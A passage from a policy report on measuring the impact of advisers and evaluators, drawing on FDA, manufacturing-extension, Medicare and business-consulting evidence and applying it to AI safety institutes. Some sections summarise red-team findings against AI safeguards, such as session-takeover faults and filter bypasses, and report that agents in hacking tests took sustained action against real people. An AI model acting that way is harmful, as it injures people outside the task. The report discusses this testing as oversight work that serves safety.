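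Fifteen cases is a very small sample. Researchers used the same standard software in all of them, so credibility may have varied too little to show an effect. The software came from the Natural Capital Project, which was also one co-author's organisation. The study also measured what decision-makers thought of the research rather than whether it was right, and an evaluator who consulted everyone and won their trust could still be wrong.

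A funder can still use the three qualities by asking officials, soon after each report, whether it arrived before the decision, whether they believed the findings, and whether they thought the evaluator had treated the developer and the public fairly. The answers help explain why a department ignored a report, which an adoption rate cannot do.

### The FDA and its advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold, has left a long public record of how it treats expert advice. Its advisory committees discuss a drug, usually in public, and vote, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

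Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's advisory committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could compare with its decisions. An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found 78% agreement across 376 voting meetings on all kinds of medical products from 2008 to 2015.

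The two studies seem to contradict each other on the direction of the disagreements. In the earlier one, the FDA was stricter than its committee in 75% of them. In the later one, 20 of the 25 disagreements over new drugs were approvals after an unfavourable vote. Much of the difference comes from when the researchers counted. Daval and colleagues give figures for both one year after each vote and 30 November 2022:

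| Date of the count | Not approved despite a favourable vote | Approved despite an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
| 30 November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than the committees in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), close to the earlier result. By late 2022 it had approved most of the drugs it had held back, along with others that the committees had voted against. Some of those approvals came years later, when new evidence may have justified them, so it would be unfair to count them as rejected advice. A funder that measures how often advice is adopted should decide in advance when to count.

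The 75% figure also needs care because the FDA departed from favourable and unfavourable recommendations at similar rates. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports a rate of 23% for favourable recommendations and 19% for unfavourable ones. The FDA was stricter than its committees in most disagreements mainly because about 70% of the recommendations were favourable.

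Agreement also partly reflects how often each side says yes. In the data on new drugs, 71% of the votes were favourable and the FDA eventually approved 78% of the drugs. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would still have agreed about 62% of the time. The actual rate of 88% is well above that, so the votes and the decisions are clearly connected, but the connection need not be influence. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations:

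- the committees often convince the FDA;
- the committees accurately predict what the FDA was going to do anyway;
- the FDA organises the committees in a way that favours the decision it wants.

The committees and the FDA's own scientists also see much of the same trial data, so two competent groups should often agree about it.

Temporary members, whom the FDA adds for particular meetings, offer one way to test the third explanation. They made up half the voters at 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, the majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. Chance could easily explain that gap, so the figures don't show whether the FDA chooses members likely to agree with it.

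The FDA also decides when to seek advice, and it held 50 of these advisory meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. An agency could keep its agreement rate high by seeking advice only when it expects to agree with it, and AI departments could do the same with their panels. A department should therefore publish both its agreement rate and a list of the important decisions on which it sought no outside advice.

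### Methods for cases with no comparison group

Most advice on AI goes to one department about one decision, so there is no similar department that went without the advice to compare it with. Policy evaluators have several partial substitutes for this comparison.

Tracing means following an idea from the adviser's report through drafts, emails and meeting notes to the final decision. *Honest advocacy for nature* did this for the Lawton Review of England's wildlife sites and the government white paper that followed it, using interviews about why the review had been influential and keyword counts from both documents. The two gave a lot of space to climate change and the economic value of nature. But those subjects were common in politics at the time, and interviewees mentioned a favourable political moment, so the government might have written much of its paper without the review. A distinctive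 proposal that appears in no earlier draft is much stronger evidence of influence than shared vocabulary.

Interviews are more reliable if they include people with different reasons to claim or deny credit. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* describes a study of how the World Health Organization made two malaria policies. The researchers interviewed 29 people from the funder, the research institutes, the expert committees and the organisation's staff, and checked their accounts against internal documents and meeting notes. They could also compare a process that people thought had gone well with one that people thought had gone badly.

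Some advice never leads to a particular decision but gradually changes how officials see a problem. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* measured decision-makers' views, because so many things affect a real decision that an effect on it would be difficult to demonstrate. A department could ask its officials the same questions about AI risks before and after a year of briefings. A change in their opinions is weaker evidence than a change in what they do, but stronger evidence than a count of briefings.

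Forecasts allow a direct check on whether an adviser was right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities an adviser gave and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the adviser gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are four invented forecasts:

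| Event within a year | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model completes the standard hacking test | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A developer refuses an evaluator access | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A company publishes the weights of a model that fails the biology test | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A particular safeguard survives a month of attacks | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.125. Four forecasts are far too few to judge anyone, and an adviser can get a good score by choosing easy questions. The funder should set the questions and give the same ones to several advisers.

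The score is almost useless for rare disasters. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, an adviser who says 2% can expect a score of 0.0196, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.0200. It would take thousands of forecasts to tell them apart. An adviser who predicts a break-in also looks wrong if the government acts on the warning and prevents it. Forecasts should therefore state their conditions, such as "if the department does not change the login system".

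Later expert review suits advice that was not given as a probability. For example, three specialists could read the advice two years later, together with the evidence available when it was given, and judge whether it was reasonable. They should not know whether the department followed it or what happened next, because people who know the outcome tend to think it was obvious. Reviewers will already know the outcome of a famous incident, but most advice does not concern one.

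If an adviser serves many organisations, the funder can create a comparison group by using a lottery to decide who gets help first, which is also a fair way to ration help. Suppose 40 public agencies want help buying AI safely and the adviser can take only 20 at a time. Six months later, 14 of the first 20 agencies and 9 of the 20 still waiting have adopted proper security rules, a gap of 25 percentage points. The margin of error is about 30 points, so even this large gap could be due to chance. The funder should count every agency that received an offer, including those that turned it down, because keener agencies are more likely to accept.

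A department with a single adviser can test whether the advice changes its decisions by choosing at random which ones the adviser studies. If it has 40 decisions ahead and the adviser can study 20, it can record what it intends to do in all 40, pick the 20 at random, and then compare how often it departed from its intentions with and without advice. This works only for routine decisions, because no department would leave an urgent danger to chance.

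### Faults that developers fixed

AI evaluators have an advantage over most advisers because a developer can sometimes fix a fault within days of hearing about it. The most detailed accounts of such fixes are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both posted on 12 September.

| Tester and system | What the tester reported | What the developer says it did | Before release? |
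|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Two faults that could let an attacker take over the agent's session; the full attack worked about half the time | Fixed them within one business day | No, CAISI attacked the released product |
| UK AISI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | More than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse | Repaired the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its filters | Unclear; testing ran from May 2025 through both launches, and OpenAI does not date the fixes |
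| Both: the filters on Anthropic's Claude models | Text with a false note that a human had reviewed it passed the filters; a disguise worked for many kinds of harmful request | Patched the first and redesigned the system because of the second | Partly; the testers found faults both before and after release |

The evaluators' own documents add little detail. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the work took place and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same, and credits CAISI's work for "concrete security improvements". The evaluators and the companies therefore agree that testing led to repairs, but only the companies under test itemise them. Even UK AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger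 appears in OpenAI's post. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, also said that developers try to fix the problems and then report back, in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint from The New York Times.

A repair made one business day after a specific report is good evidence that the report caused it. How long the fault would have lasted without the report is less clear. OpenAI says other testers spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards, and some of them might have found the same weaknesses. No one knows whether criminals would have used those weaknesses.

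Safeguards also need retesting after each repair. Davies's team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. The earlier repairs may still have worked, because both the models and the attacks have changed. The time that skilled attackers need is probably a better measure of progress than the number of repairs. OpenAI says that, towards the end of the 2025 work, developing a general method of attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

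The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed somewhat more than this in the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, where he spoke of finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used". That is true of some faults, but CAISI found the ones in ChatGPT Agent after its launch. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the testing helps companies make release decisions. Neither company's post describes delaying, limiting or cancelling a launch because of what the government testers found.

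An evaluator can improve a launch only if it sees the model beforehand, and early access became harder to get in 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute was to receive Claude Mythos 5.1 only after its release, too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might withhold new models from the institute. A fall in the number of faults fixed before release could therefore reflect reduced access rather than safer models or weaker testers.

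Testing can also cause harm, which the funder should subtract from the benefits. In summer 2026, agents in UK AISI's hacking tests took what the institute calls sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, redesigning the tests and starting to monitor them as they ran (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The harm includes the weeks of lost testing as well as the effect on those people.

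All these accounts come from the institute, its ministers or the companies it tests, as does *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025). A director's account of his own organisation helps show what it did, but an outside reviewer, such as the UK's National Audit Office, would be better placed to judge what difference it made. The reviewer would need to see the institute's unpublished reports, the developers' replies and the government decisions that followed.

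The institute's Alignment Project grants need a different test. The first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to expect many results. Counting published papers would mislead, because good researchers would publish without the grants. A reviewer could instead compare what projects just above and just below the funding cutoff produce over the next few years.

### When only successes are published

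Suppose a developer announces that it fixed 12 faults an evaluator had found. That is 80% of the faults if the evaluator reported 15, but only 20% if it reported 60, and the worst may be among the 48 left unfixed. Readers of the announcement can't tell how many faults the evaluator reported, how many it missed, how many of its reports were false alarms, or how many repairs the developer had already scheduled.

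Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful responses. The institute had by then published detailed evaluations of only two models, though it has published more since. The attack totals show that the safeguards were weak, but even numbers this large do not show how many weaknesses the developers repaired.

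Funders also cannot use success stories to compare evaluators, because an evaluator whose client publishes a lot will seem more effective than one whose client never publishes anything.

The details of an unrepaired fault may have to stay secret, but totals are much less dangerous. The funder can ask for them as a condition of the contract, and can use the same device as for policy advice, a record made in advance:

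1. Before testing begins, the developer gives a neutral official a sealed list of the faults it already knows about and when it plans to fix them. Each entry has to be specific enough for someone else to reproduce the fault.
2. The evaluator reports its findings without seeing the list.
3. The official compares the two and later publishes the totals.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator reports 20 faults, 8 of which were already on the developer's list. Of the 12 new ones, the developer fixes 9 before release and 2 afterwards, and decides not to fix 1. The evaluator can then be credited with at most 9 of the fixes made before release, though a press release might claim 17 by including the 8 known faults. The official should also publish, in general terms, how serious the unfixed fault is, and report any incident that the testing caused.

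## What evaluations of publicly funded assistance programmes found

For decades, governments have paid outside bodies to advise factories, hospitals and small businesses. Some of these programmes have thousands of clients, so researchers can compare organisations that received help with similar ones that received none. The programmes also publish figures on their own success, and outsiders have checked those figures in several cases.

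### How the US advises small manufacturers

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) helps small and medium-sized manufacturers with matters such as factory layout, quality control and finding new customers. Congress created it in 1988. NIST oversees it and signs cooperative agreements with the non-profits, universities and state agencies that run its centres in every state and Puerto Rico. *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension Services on Establishment Performance* (Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues, 2017) reports that the network serves 7,000 to 8,000 clients a year and has more than 1,400 staff and over 2,400 outside specialists.

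Federal money covers up to half of a centre's costs, and the centre must raise the rest, mainly from its state government and client fees. An award lasts up to five years. NIST can then renew it for up to five more without a competition, depending on the centre's performance reviews, its compliance with the award's terms and the money available.

Cost sharing encourages centres to offer help that manufacturers will pay for, but it can also distort which clients they choose. Youtie notes in *An Evaluation of the MEP* that the programme's three aims can conflict: reaching many manufacturers, raising enough revenue and making a difference to clients. A centre short of money might prefer a factory that can pay for a long project to a workshop that needs the help more.

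### What clients reported and what census data showed

NIST surveys clients about the economic effects of the help they received, and relies heavily on their answers when deciding whether a centre deserves more funding. Centres therefore benefit when clients report large gains, and clients who like their adviser have little reason to estimate conservatively. A single answer can also dominate the total. If 99 clients each report a gain of $50,000 and one reports $20 million, that one client accounts for 80% of the centre's reported gains.

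Published figures can also be hard to interpret. The Enterprise Innovation Institute's *Georgia Manufacturing Extension Partnership (GaMEP) Funding Renewed for Five Years* claims that Georgia's centre generated $294 in 2024 for every state dollar allocated to manufacturing projects. State money is only part of the cost, and the claim includes no estimate of what the manufacturers would have achieved without the centre.

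Census records allow a stricter test, because factories report their output and workforce to the Census Bureau whether or not they received help. Jarmin (1999), in *Evaluating the impact of manufacturing extension on productivity growth*, compared clients with other factories between 1987 and 1992. In simplified form, his equation was:

Δlog(Y/L) = a + bE + cΔlog(K/L) + dΔlog(L) + e

Y is the value a factory adds to the materials it buys, L is the number of workers, K is its capital, and Δ means the change over the five years. E is 1 for a client and 0 for any other factory, and e covers everything the equation leaves out. The main estimate, b, is the difference in productivity growth between clients and other factories of similar size and investment.

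Jarmin's estimates of that difference ranged from 3.4% to 16%, depending on the method. The range is wide because manufacturers chose whether to seek help. Those with fast-growing sales but below-average productivity were more likely to become clients, and they might have caught up without help. To allow for this, Jarmin used the presence of a centre in a factory's metropolitan area to help predict whether the factory would become a client. That works only if a nearby centre affects productivity solely through the help it gives.

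His data also came from a time when few centres existed. *Evaluating the Impact of MEP Services on Establishment Performance* (Ordowich and colleagues, 2012) matched client and census records for 1997 to 2002, and Lipscomb and colleagues extended the work to 2007. The later results are much less favourable.

| Study and period | Method | Clients' productivity relative to other factories |
|---|---|---|
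| Jarmin, 1987–1992 | Compares growth, with and without a correction for who seeks help | 3.4% to 16% more growth |
| Lipscomb and colleagues, 1997–2002 | Compares growth | Significantly less growth |
| Lipscomb and colleagues, 1997–2002 | Allows for starting productivity | 1.9% higher |
| Lipscomb and colleagues, 2002–2007 | Compares growth | About 1% more growth; could be chance |
| Lipscomb and colleagues, 2002–2007 | Allows for starting productivity | 1.4% lower; could be chance |

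The later study uses two methods. Comparing growth removes lasting differences between factories, such as the skill of their managers, and allowing for starting productivity corrects for any lead or lag clients had at the outset. Lipscomb and colleagues treat the two results as bounds on the likely effect, and for 2002 to 2007 the range between them includes zero. The estimate of about 1% has a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1% to a gain of 3%.

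Lipscomb and colleagues also found that clients' sales per production worker grew by 2.6% more, a difference that chance would seldom produce. But sales are a weaker measure than value added, because a factory can raise its sales per worker by buying in more finished parts.

They warn that their results may understate the benefit. They could confidently match only about 7,500 of the 38,067 manufacturers that had received help, so some of the rest probably ended up in the comparison group. Even if all of the roughly 30,500 did, they would make up only about a tenth of that group, and correcting for this would raise an estimate of 1.0% to about 1.1%.

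The study's summary is more positive than its figures. It reports that, in every model, productivity grew significantly faster among clients with fewer than 20 workers. But in the growth comparison for 2002 to 2007, these clients' estimated gain of 3.0% is well within the range that chance could produce. Clients with 100 to 249 workers, the medium-sized factories that centres often regard as their best clients, did significantly worse than similar non-clients.

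Clients were also 18% less likely to close, though part of that difference may have nothing to do with the advice. A factory that closed in 1998 had only a year or so to become a client, while one that survived until 2007 had ten, so factories that survived longer were more likely to be counted as clients.

NIST commissioned the study, and one of the researchers, Jan Youtie, worked at the Georgia Tech institute that houses Georgia's MEP centre. The modest results suggest that these ties did not determine the findings, but the ties may partly explain the generous summary. A department that commissions a study of its own adviser should check the summary against the tables.

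### Ohio's accounts and the funding freeze

Some financial figures were unreliable, as were the client surveys. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NIST MEP Awards to Ohio Department of Development* (2026) examined one of the largest recipients of MEP money. The state agency had received almost $52 million since October 2016 and passed most of it to regional bodies, which advised manufacturers. The auditors questioned $20.9 million of costs and found nearly $2.8 million of income that the agency had failed to report to NIST.

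Some of the faults arose from a cost-sharing rule that required the agency to match the federal money. The auditors found that the agency had overstated its share by almost $5 million. It counted the same $324,290 in two years, and one regional body recorded about $3.5 million of revenue as spending. The agency also failed to check the economic benefits that clients reported, and the auditors said the centre continued to overstate its performance.

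Questioned costs are not proof of fraud, and NIST still has to decide how much to recover. NIST suspended the award in December 2025, eight months before the audit was final. Officials at the regional bodies said in Signal Ohio's *Federal auditors questioned spending on T-shirts, events before pulling funding* that the state had approved all their expenses and that the suspension had surprised them.

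By then the whole programme was in difficulty. In a June 2026 letter reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Cantwell & Peters Seek GAO Audit into Secretary Lutnick's Unauthorized Dismantling*, two Democratic senators wrote that NIST had been withholding and delaying centres' money since April 2025, and that 90% of centres had frozen hiring or laid off staff. The Commerce Department justified its actions by citing the Inspector General's findings on executive pay and overstated benefits. The senators replied that the Inspector General had told Democratic committee staff that these findings were not grounds for defunding the programme. Their account is partisan, but Semafor's *Senators want to restore manufacturing program cut by Trump* reported a bill from two Democrats and two Republicans to restore the funding. The president's latest budget request proposed ending the programme.

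Putre (2026) reported in *13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo* that thirteen centres were still waiting for their renewals in early July. Later that month NIST opened a competition to run centres in 14 places, with applications due by 21 August. On 15 September NIST (2026) announced more than $30 million for centres in 11 states and Puerto Rico. Putre's *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored* reported that Ohio's funding had also returned, but that a trade association, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, was now in charge instead of the state.

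The faults in Ohio justified stopping payments there, but were a poor reason to leave centres in other states without money. A funder that oversees many bodies can avoid this by suspending only the award in question and letting another centre serve the suspended centre's clients in the meantime. It should also have the right to inspect the accounts of every organisation that spends its money, since most of the problems in Ohio occurred in organisations one level below the agency that signed the agreement.

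### The dispute over Medicare's quality organisations

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, also pays outside bodies, called Quality Improvement Organizations (QIOs), to help hospitals, nursing homes and doctors improve care. Until 2014, the same QIO in each state usually both gave this advice and reviewed individual cases, including patients' complaints and appeals against being sent home too early.

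In *Do Quality Improvement Organizations Improve the Quality of Hospital Care for Medicare Beneficiaries?* (2005), Snyder and Anderson compared hospitals that worked actively with their QIO with hospitals that did not. They used patient records from five states and the District of Columbia to track 15 measures of good care for conditions such as heart attacks, strokes and pneumonia. On 14 of the 15 measures, the participating hospitals improved no more than the others.

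The comparison has two main weaknesses. Hospitals volunteered, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A QIO might also have influenced hospitals in the "non-participating" group through state-wide meetings and published advice, which would hide some of its effect. Even so, the result weakens the argument, made by the programme's supporters, that rising standards of care showed its success, because standards were also rising in hospitals that had taken little part.

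Rollow and colleagues, several of whom worked for the federal agency that runs Medicare, published a more favourable study in 2006, *Assessment of the Medicare Quality Improvement Organization Program*. It covered a later contract period and more kinds of care. Nursing homes, home health agencies and doctors' offices that the QIOs had recruited for intensive help improved more than others on 18 of 20 measures. Nursing homes and home health agencies also improved more on the measures they had chosen to work on than on the rest.

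For hospitals, though, the study did not settle the dispute. It found improvement on 19 of 21 hospital measures, but it had no unassisted hospitals for comparison because the QIOs were by then supposed to work with every hospital in their state. Medicare had also begun to tie some of hospitals' payments to reporting on quality, which could have produced much of the improvement. In nursing homes, managers may have chosen to work on problems they already planned to fix. Rollow and colleagues acknowledged that self-selection and general trends may have contributed to their results.

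The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, reviewed the programme at Congress's request. Its 2006 report, *Medicare's Quality Improvement Organization Program*, concluded that care had improved but that the evidence could not show how much the QIOs had contributed. It recommended that the QIOs concentrate on assistance and that different organisations handle complaints, appeals and other case reviews.

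Medicare separated case review from assistance in August 2014. Two contractors took over case review for the whole country, and 14 regional organisations took over assistance. At about the same time, contracts grew from three years to five and began to cover several states each. Any later change in the quality of care could therefore have come from the new regions or the longer contracts rather than the separation. No published study appears to isolate the separation's effect.

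### Why one body should not both help and judge

The case for separating the adviser's role from that of ruling on complaints rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. A hospital that wants useful advice has to show its adviser what is going wrong. If the same organisation also rules on patients' complaints, the hospital has a reason to show it less. The adviser needs hospitals to take part in its projects, so it may hesitate to rule against them. It would also be judging its own work if a heart patient complained after it had spent a year helping the hospital redesign its treatment of heart attacks.

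A combined body has some advantages. Its advisers can learn from complaints where help is needed, and an organisation that already knows a hospital can work faster than one that doesn't. Using separate contractors also means paying for two sets of offices and managers. Separate reviewers can share some of what they learn by publishing common problems without naming patients, but this is slower and less detailed than a conversation between colleagues.

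AI evaluators face the same conflict when they advise developers on repairs, even if they charge nothing, because their reputation then depends partly on whether the repair works. The simplest remedy is to let the evaluator describe the fault and how to reproduce it, and to have a different team judge the repair.

Separating advisers from evaluators is harder in a field with so few specialists. Splitting a team of eight into four advisers and four evaluators could leave both groups too weak. A small institute could instead rotate the roles, so that staff who advise one developer on its safeguards later assess another developer's. The institute would still have an interest in appearing useful, so high-stakes decisions still need a second, external evaluator.

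### Trials of business advice

Clients chose to take part, which complicated all the MEP and Medicare studies. Three trials avoided this problem by offering advice at random.

For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues approached 66 textile firms near Mumbai, and 17 agreed to take part. Consultants spent a month examining every firm's factories and recommending improvements. They stayed for four more months in the factories of 11 randomly chosen firms to help carry out the recommendations. Productivity in those factories rose by about 17% in the first year relative to the factories that received only the diagnosis.

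This is unusually direct evidence on the intensity of support, because both groups received expert advice from the same consultancy. Advice alone helped much less than advice combined with hands-on help in carrying it out. But the sample was small, and the firms were keen enough to accept months of disruption. When the researchers returned about eight years later, the factories had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still better managed than the comparison group.

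In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (2018), Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar studied a programme that was closer to ordinary public assistance. They offered 150 of 432 businesses in the Mexican state of Puebla a year of weekly sessions with a local consultant at a heavily subsidised price. Productivity and profits relative to assets improved. Five years after the programme, the businesses that had received the offer had about 50% more employees than those that had not, according to social security records.

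Only about half of the businesses that were offered a consultant accepted, so the effect on those that did may have been even larger. But the records cover only registered workers, and some businesses may have registered people they already employed. The trial tested the whole package at once, so it cannot show whether the consultants' skill, the weekly meetings or the length of the programme mattered most.

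The UK's Growth Vouchers programme, which began in 2014, offered small businesses up to £2,000 towards the cost of advice, as long as they paid at least as much themselves. The government randomly chose which applicants received vouchers and whether each business assessed its needs online or in person with an adviser. Businesses with a voucher then chose an adviser from an online marketplace.

Every voucher let the business choose its own adviser, so the trial could measure the value of the whole offer but could not isolate the value of choosing. To isolate it, the government would have had to assign advisers to some businesses and let others pick their own. None of the three trials compared good providers with poor ones. The Indian consultants came from a large international firm and the Mexican ones from small local firms, but the businesses they advised were so different that comparing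 the results would be a poor way to judge the consultants.

### An early look at a fund for AI training

The UK later let businesses choose their own training provider under the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund. The fund offered to pay up to half the cost of AI training for staff at small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026) presents the first phase of Ipsos's evaluation for the department.

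| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Businesses the government hoped to fund | 2,000 |
| Businesses that applied | 553 |
| Successful applicants | 327 |
| Businesses that claimed the money | 181 |
| Planned budget | £7.4 million |
| Grants paid | £381,096 |

The fund spent about 5% of its £7.4 million budget, or roughly £2,100 for each business that claimed. The separate evaluation budget was £150,000, almost two-fifths of the amount spent on grants. That would have been sensible if the fund had spent its full budget, and nobody intended the evaluation budget to be so large relative to the grants.

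Businesses had to find their own courses, which was an obstacle for some. In a survey of successful applicants, 42% had a course in mind before they applied, while 18% struggled to find one that met their needs. Ipsos suggests that a future fund might offer a list of approved courses. Delays made the problem worse. The government had planned to send grant agreements in June 2024 but did not send some until October, and by then some businesses had paid for the training themselves or no longer needed it.

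An early evaluation is good for finding faults like these while people still remember them, but much less useful for judging whether the fund changed anything. Only 73 successful applicants (22%) answered the survey, and they were clearly not typical. Of these, 95% said they intended to claim their grant, but only 55% of all successful applicants claimed theirs. Their other answers may be just as unrepresentative.

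The survey also recorded expectations more often than results. A third of the businesses expected higher productivity, which is weak evidence of how many would achieve it. Of the employees who responded, 64% had already received other AI training in the past year. This supports DSIT's conclusion that the fund reached many firms already committed to training their staff, and so may have paid for some courses that would have gone ahead anyway.

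The government had planned a randomised trial but dropped it because too few businesses applied. That was reasonable for measuring productivity, where any effect would probably be small. But a trial might still have shown whether the grants led more businesses to train their staff. If half of the 327 successful applicants would have done so without a grant, a trial that gave grants to a random half of the 327 would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point increase in the share that trained staff. However, it would also have meant refusing grants to eligible businesses when the fund had millions of pounds left over.

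A later phase will link the businesses to national economic records, which will give evaluators better outcomes to measure. Without random assignment, however, they will still have to find comparison firms that were equally keen on AI but received no assistance. The government would have done better to test demand with a few hundred firms before setting the budget.

### Which features anyone has tested

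Officials who design a new body often copy the structure of an older one that seems to work, even though that structure may have had little to do with the older body's success.

| Feature | What the evidence can show |
|---|---|
| Help with carrying out advice, beyond a diagnosis | Tested at random in India, with a large benefit |
| A year of subsidised consulting | Tested at random in Mexico, but only as a package |
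| Assessing needs online or in person | Varied at random in the UK trial |
| The client's choice of provider | Present in two UK programmes, but never compared with assignment |
| The provider's quality | Never varied separately |
| Cost sharing | Required of every MEP centre, so there was no comparison |
| Five-year awards with reviews and renewed competition | Required of every MEP centre, so there was no comparison |
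| Running a centre as a non-profit, a university unit or a state agency | Varied between MEP centres, but not at random, and the main studies did not compare them |
| Separating case review from assistance | Introduced alongside longer contracts and larger regions |

Legal form would be one of the easier features in the table to study further. Lipscomb and colleagues had data on each centre's type, staff and funding, but they examined the programme as a whole and warned that results for individual centres would be less reliable. Comparing all the university centres with all the non-profit ones would give larger groups than comparing individual centres. The two types might serve different industries, so the comparison would suggest explanations without proving them.

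Without these tests, an official who adopts cost sharing or periodic competition is relying on judgement and should say so, though both may still be good ideas. The best evidence on how to organise a third party's work still comes from the pollution audit experiment in Gujarat, which also changed several things at once.

### How far the lessons apply to AI safety

A manufacturing adviser has thousands of possible clients, each of which produces annual sales and output figures. An AI safety body may work with fewer than ten leading developers, and the harms it is meant to prevent may not occur for years, whether or not it helps.

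The small number of clients would by itself make most of the methods used in this research unworkable. The census comparison for 2002 to 2007 included roughly 5,000 MEP clients and still had a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With ten clients, the margin would be about 22 times as wide, or 45 points, even if AI developers varied no more than factories do.

Rare harms make the problem worse. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident in any year, and good advice would halve it to 2.5%. A trial would need about 900 company-years with the advice and another 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. With five developers in each group, that would take about 180 years. It would take even longer if incidents at different developers shared a cause, such as a flaw in software they all use.

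Cost sharing transfers badly to AI evaluation for a different reason, which is that a developer who pays an evaluator gains influence over it. When a manufacturer pays towards advice, the payment suggests that it finds the advice useful. An evaluator required to raise half its budget elsewhere would probably turn to developers, so a government that wants to share the cost should seek money from other governments, foundations or a pooled fund.

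Evidence that vouchers worked well for business advice would not justify letting developers choose their evaluators, because a developer may gain from a lenient evaluator, whereas a factory owner who picks a bad consultant loses money.

The finding on intensity is more useful, at least for advisers. A department that receives a report on how to test its AI systems may do no better than the Indian factories that were only told what to change. Paying the adviser to stay for a few months and help staff run the first tests could be worth more than a longer report. The contract should also include a visit a year or two later, since many of the factories' new practices did not last. An adviser who helped set up the tests should not judge how well the department runs them.

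The lessons about money and records transfer best to AI safety, because they don't depend on how many clients there are or how often harm occurs. Anyone can check whether a body counted the same contribution twice or whether its subcontractors reported their income. A department can also verify a random sample of the benefits that an adviser's clients report, instead of just adding them up.

Some parts of AI safety work produce enough cases for a randomised experiment. There are few developers, but their products contain many separate safeguards, such as filters for different kinds of harmful request. A funder could randomly choose 20 of 40 safeguards for an adviser to help improve, then have another team measure how long each of the 40 takes to defeat, without knowing which had received help. With 20 in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.9 standard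 deviations. Developers would also have to agree to leave the other 20 safeguards without the adviser's help until the test was over, so the funder should exclude any whose failure could cause serious harm in the meantime.
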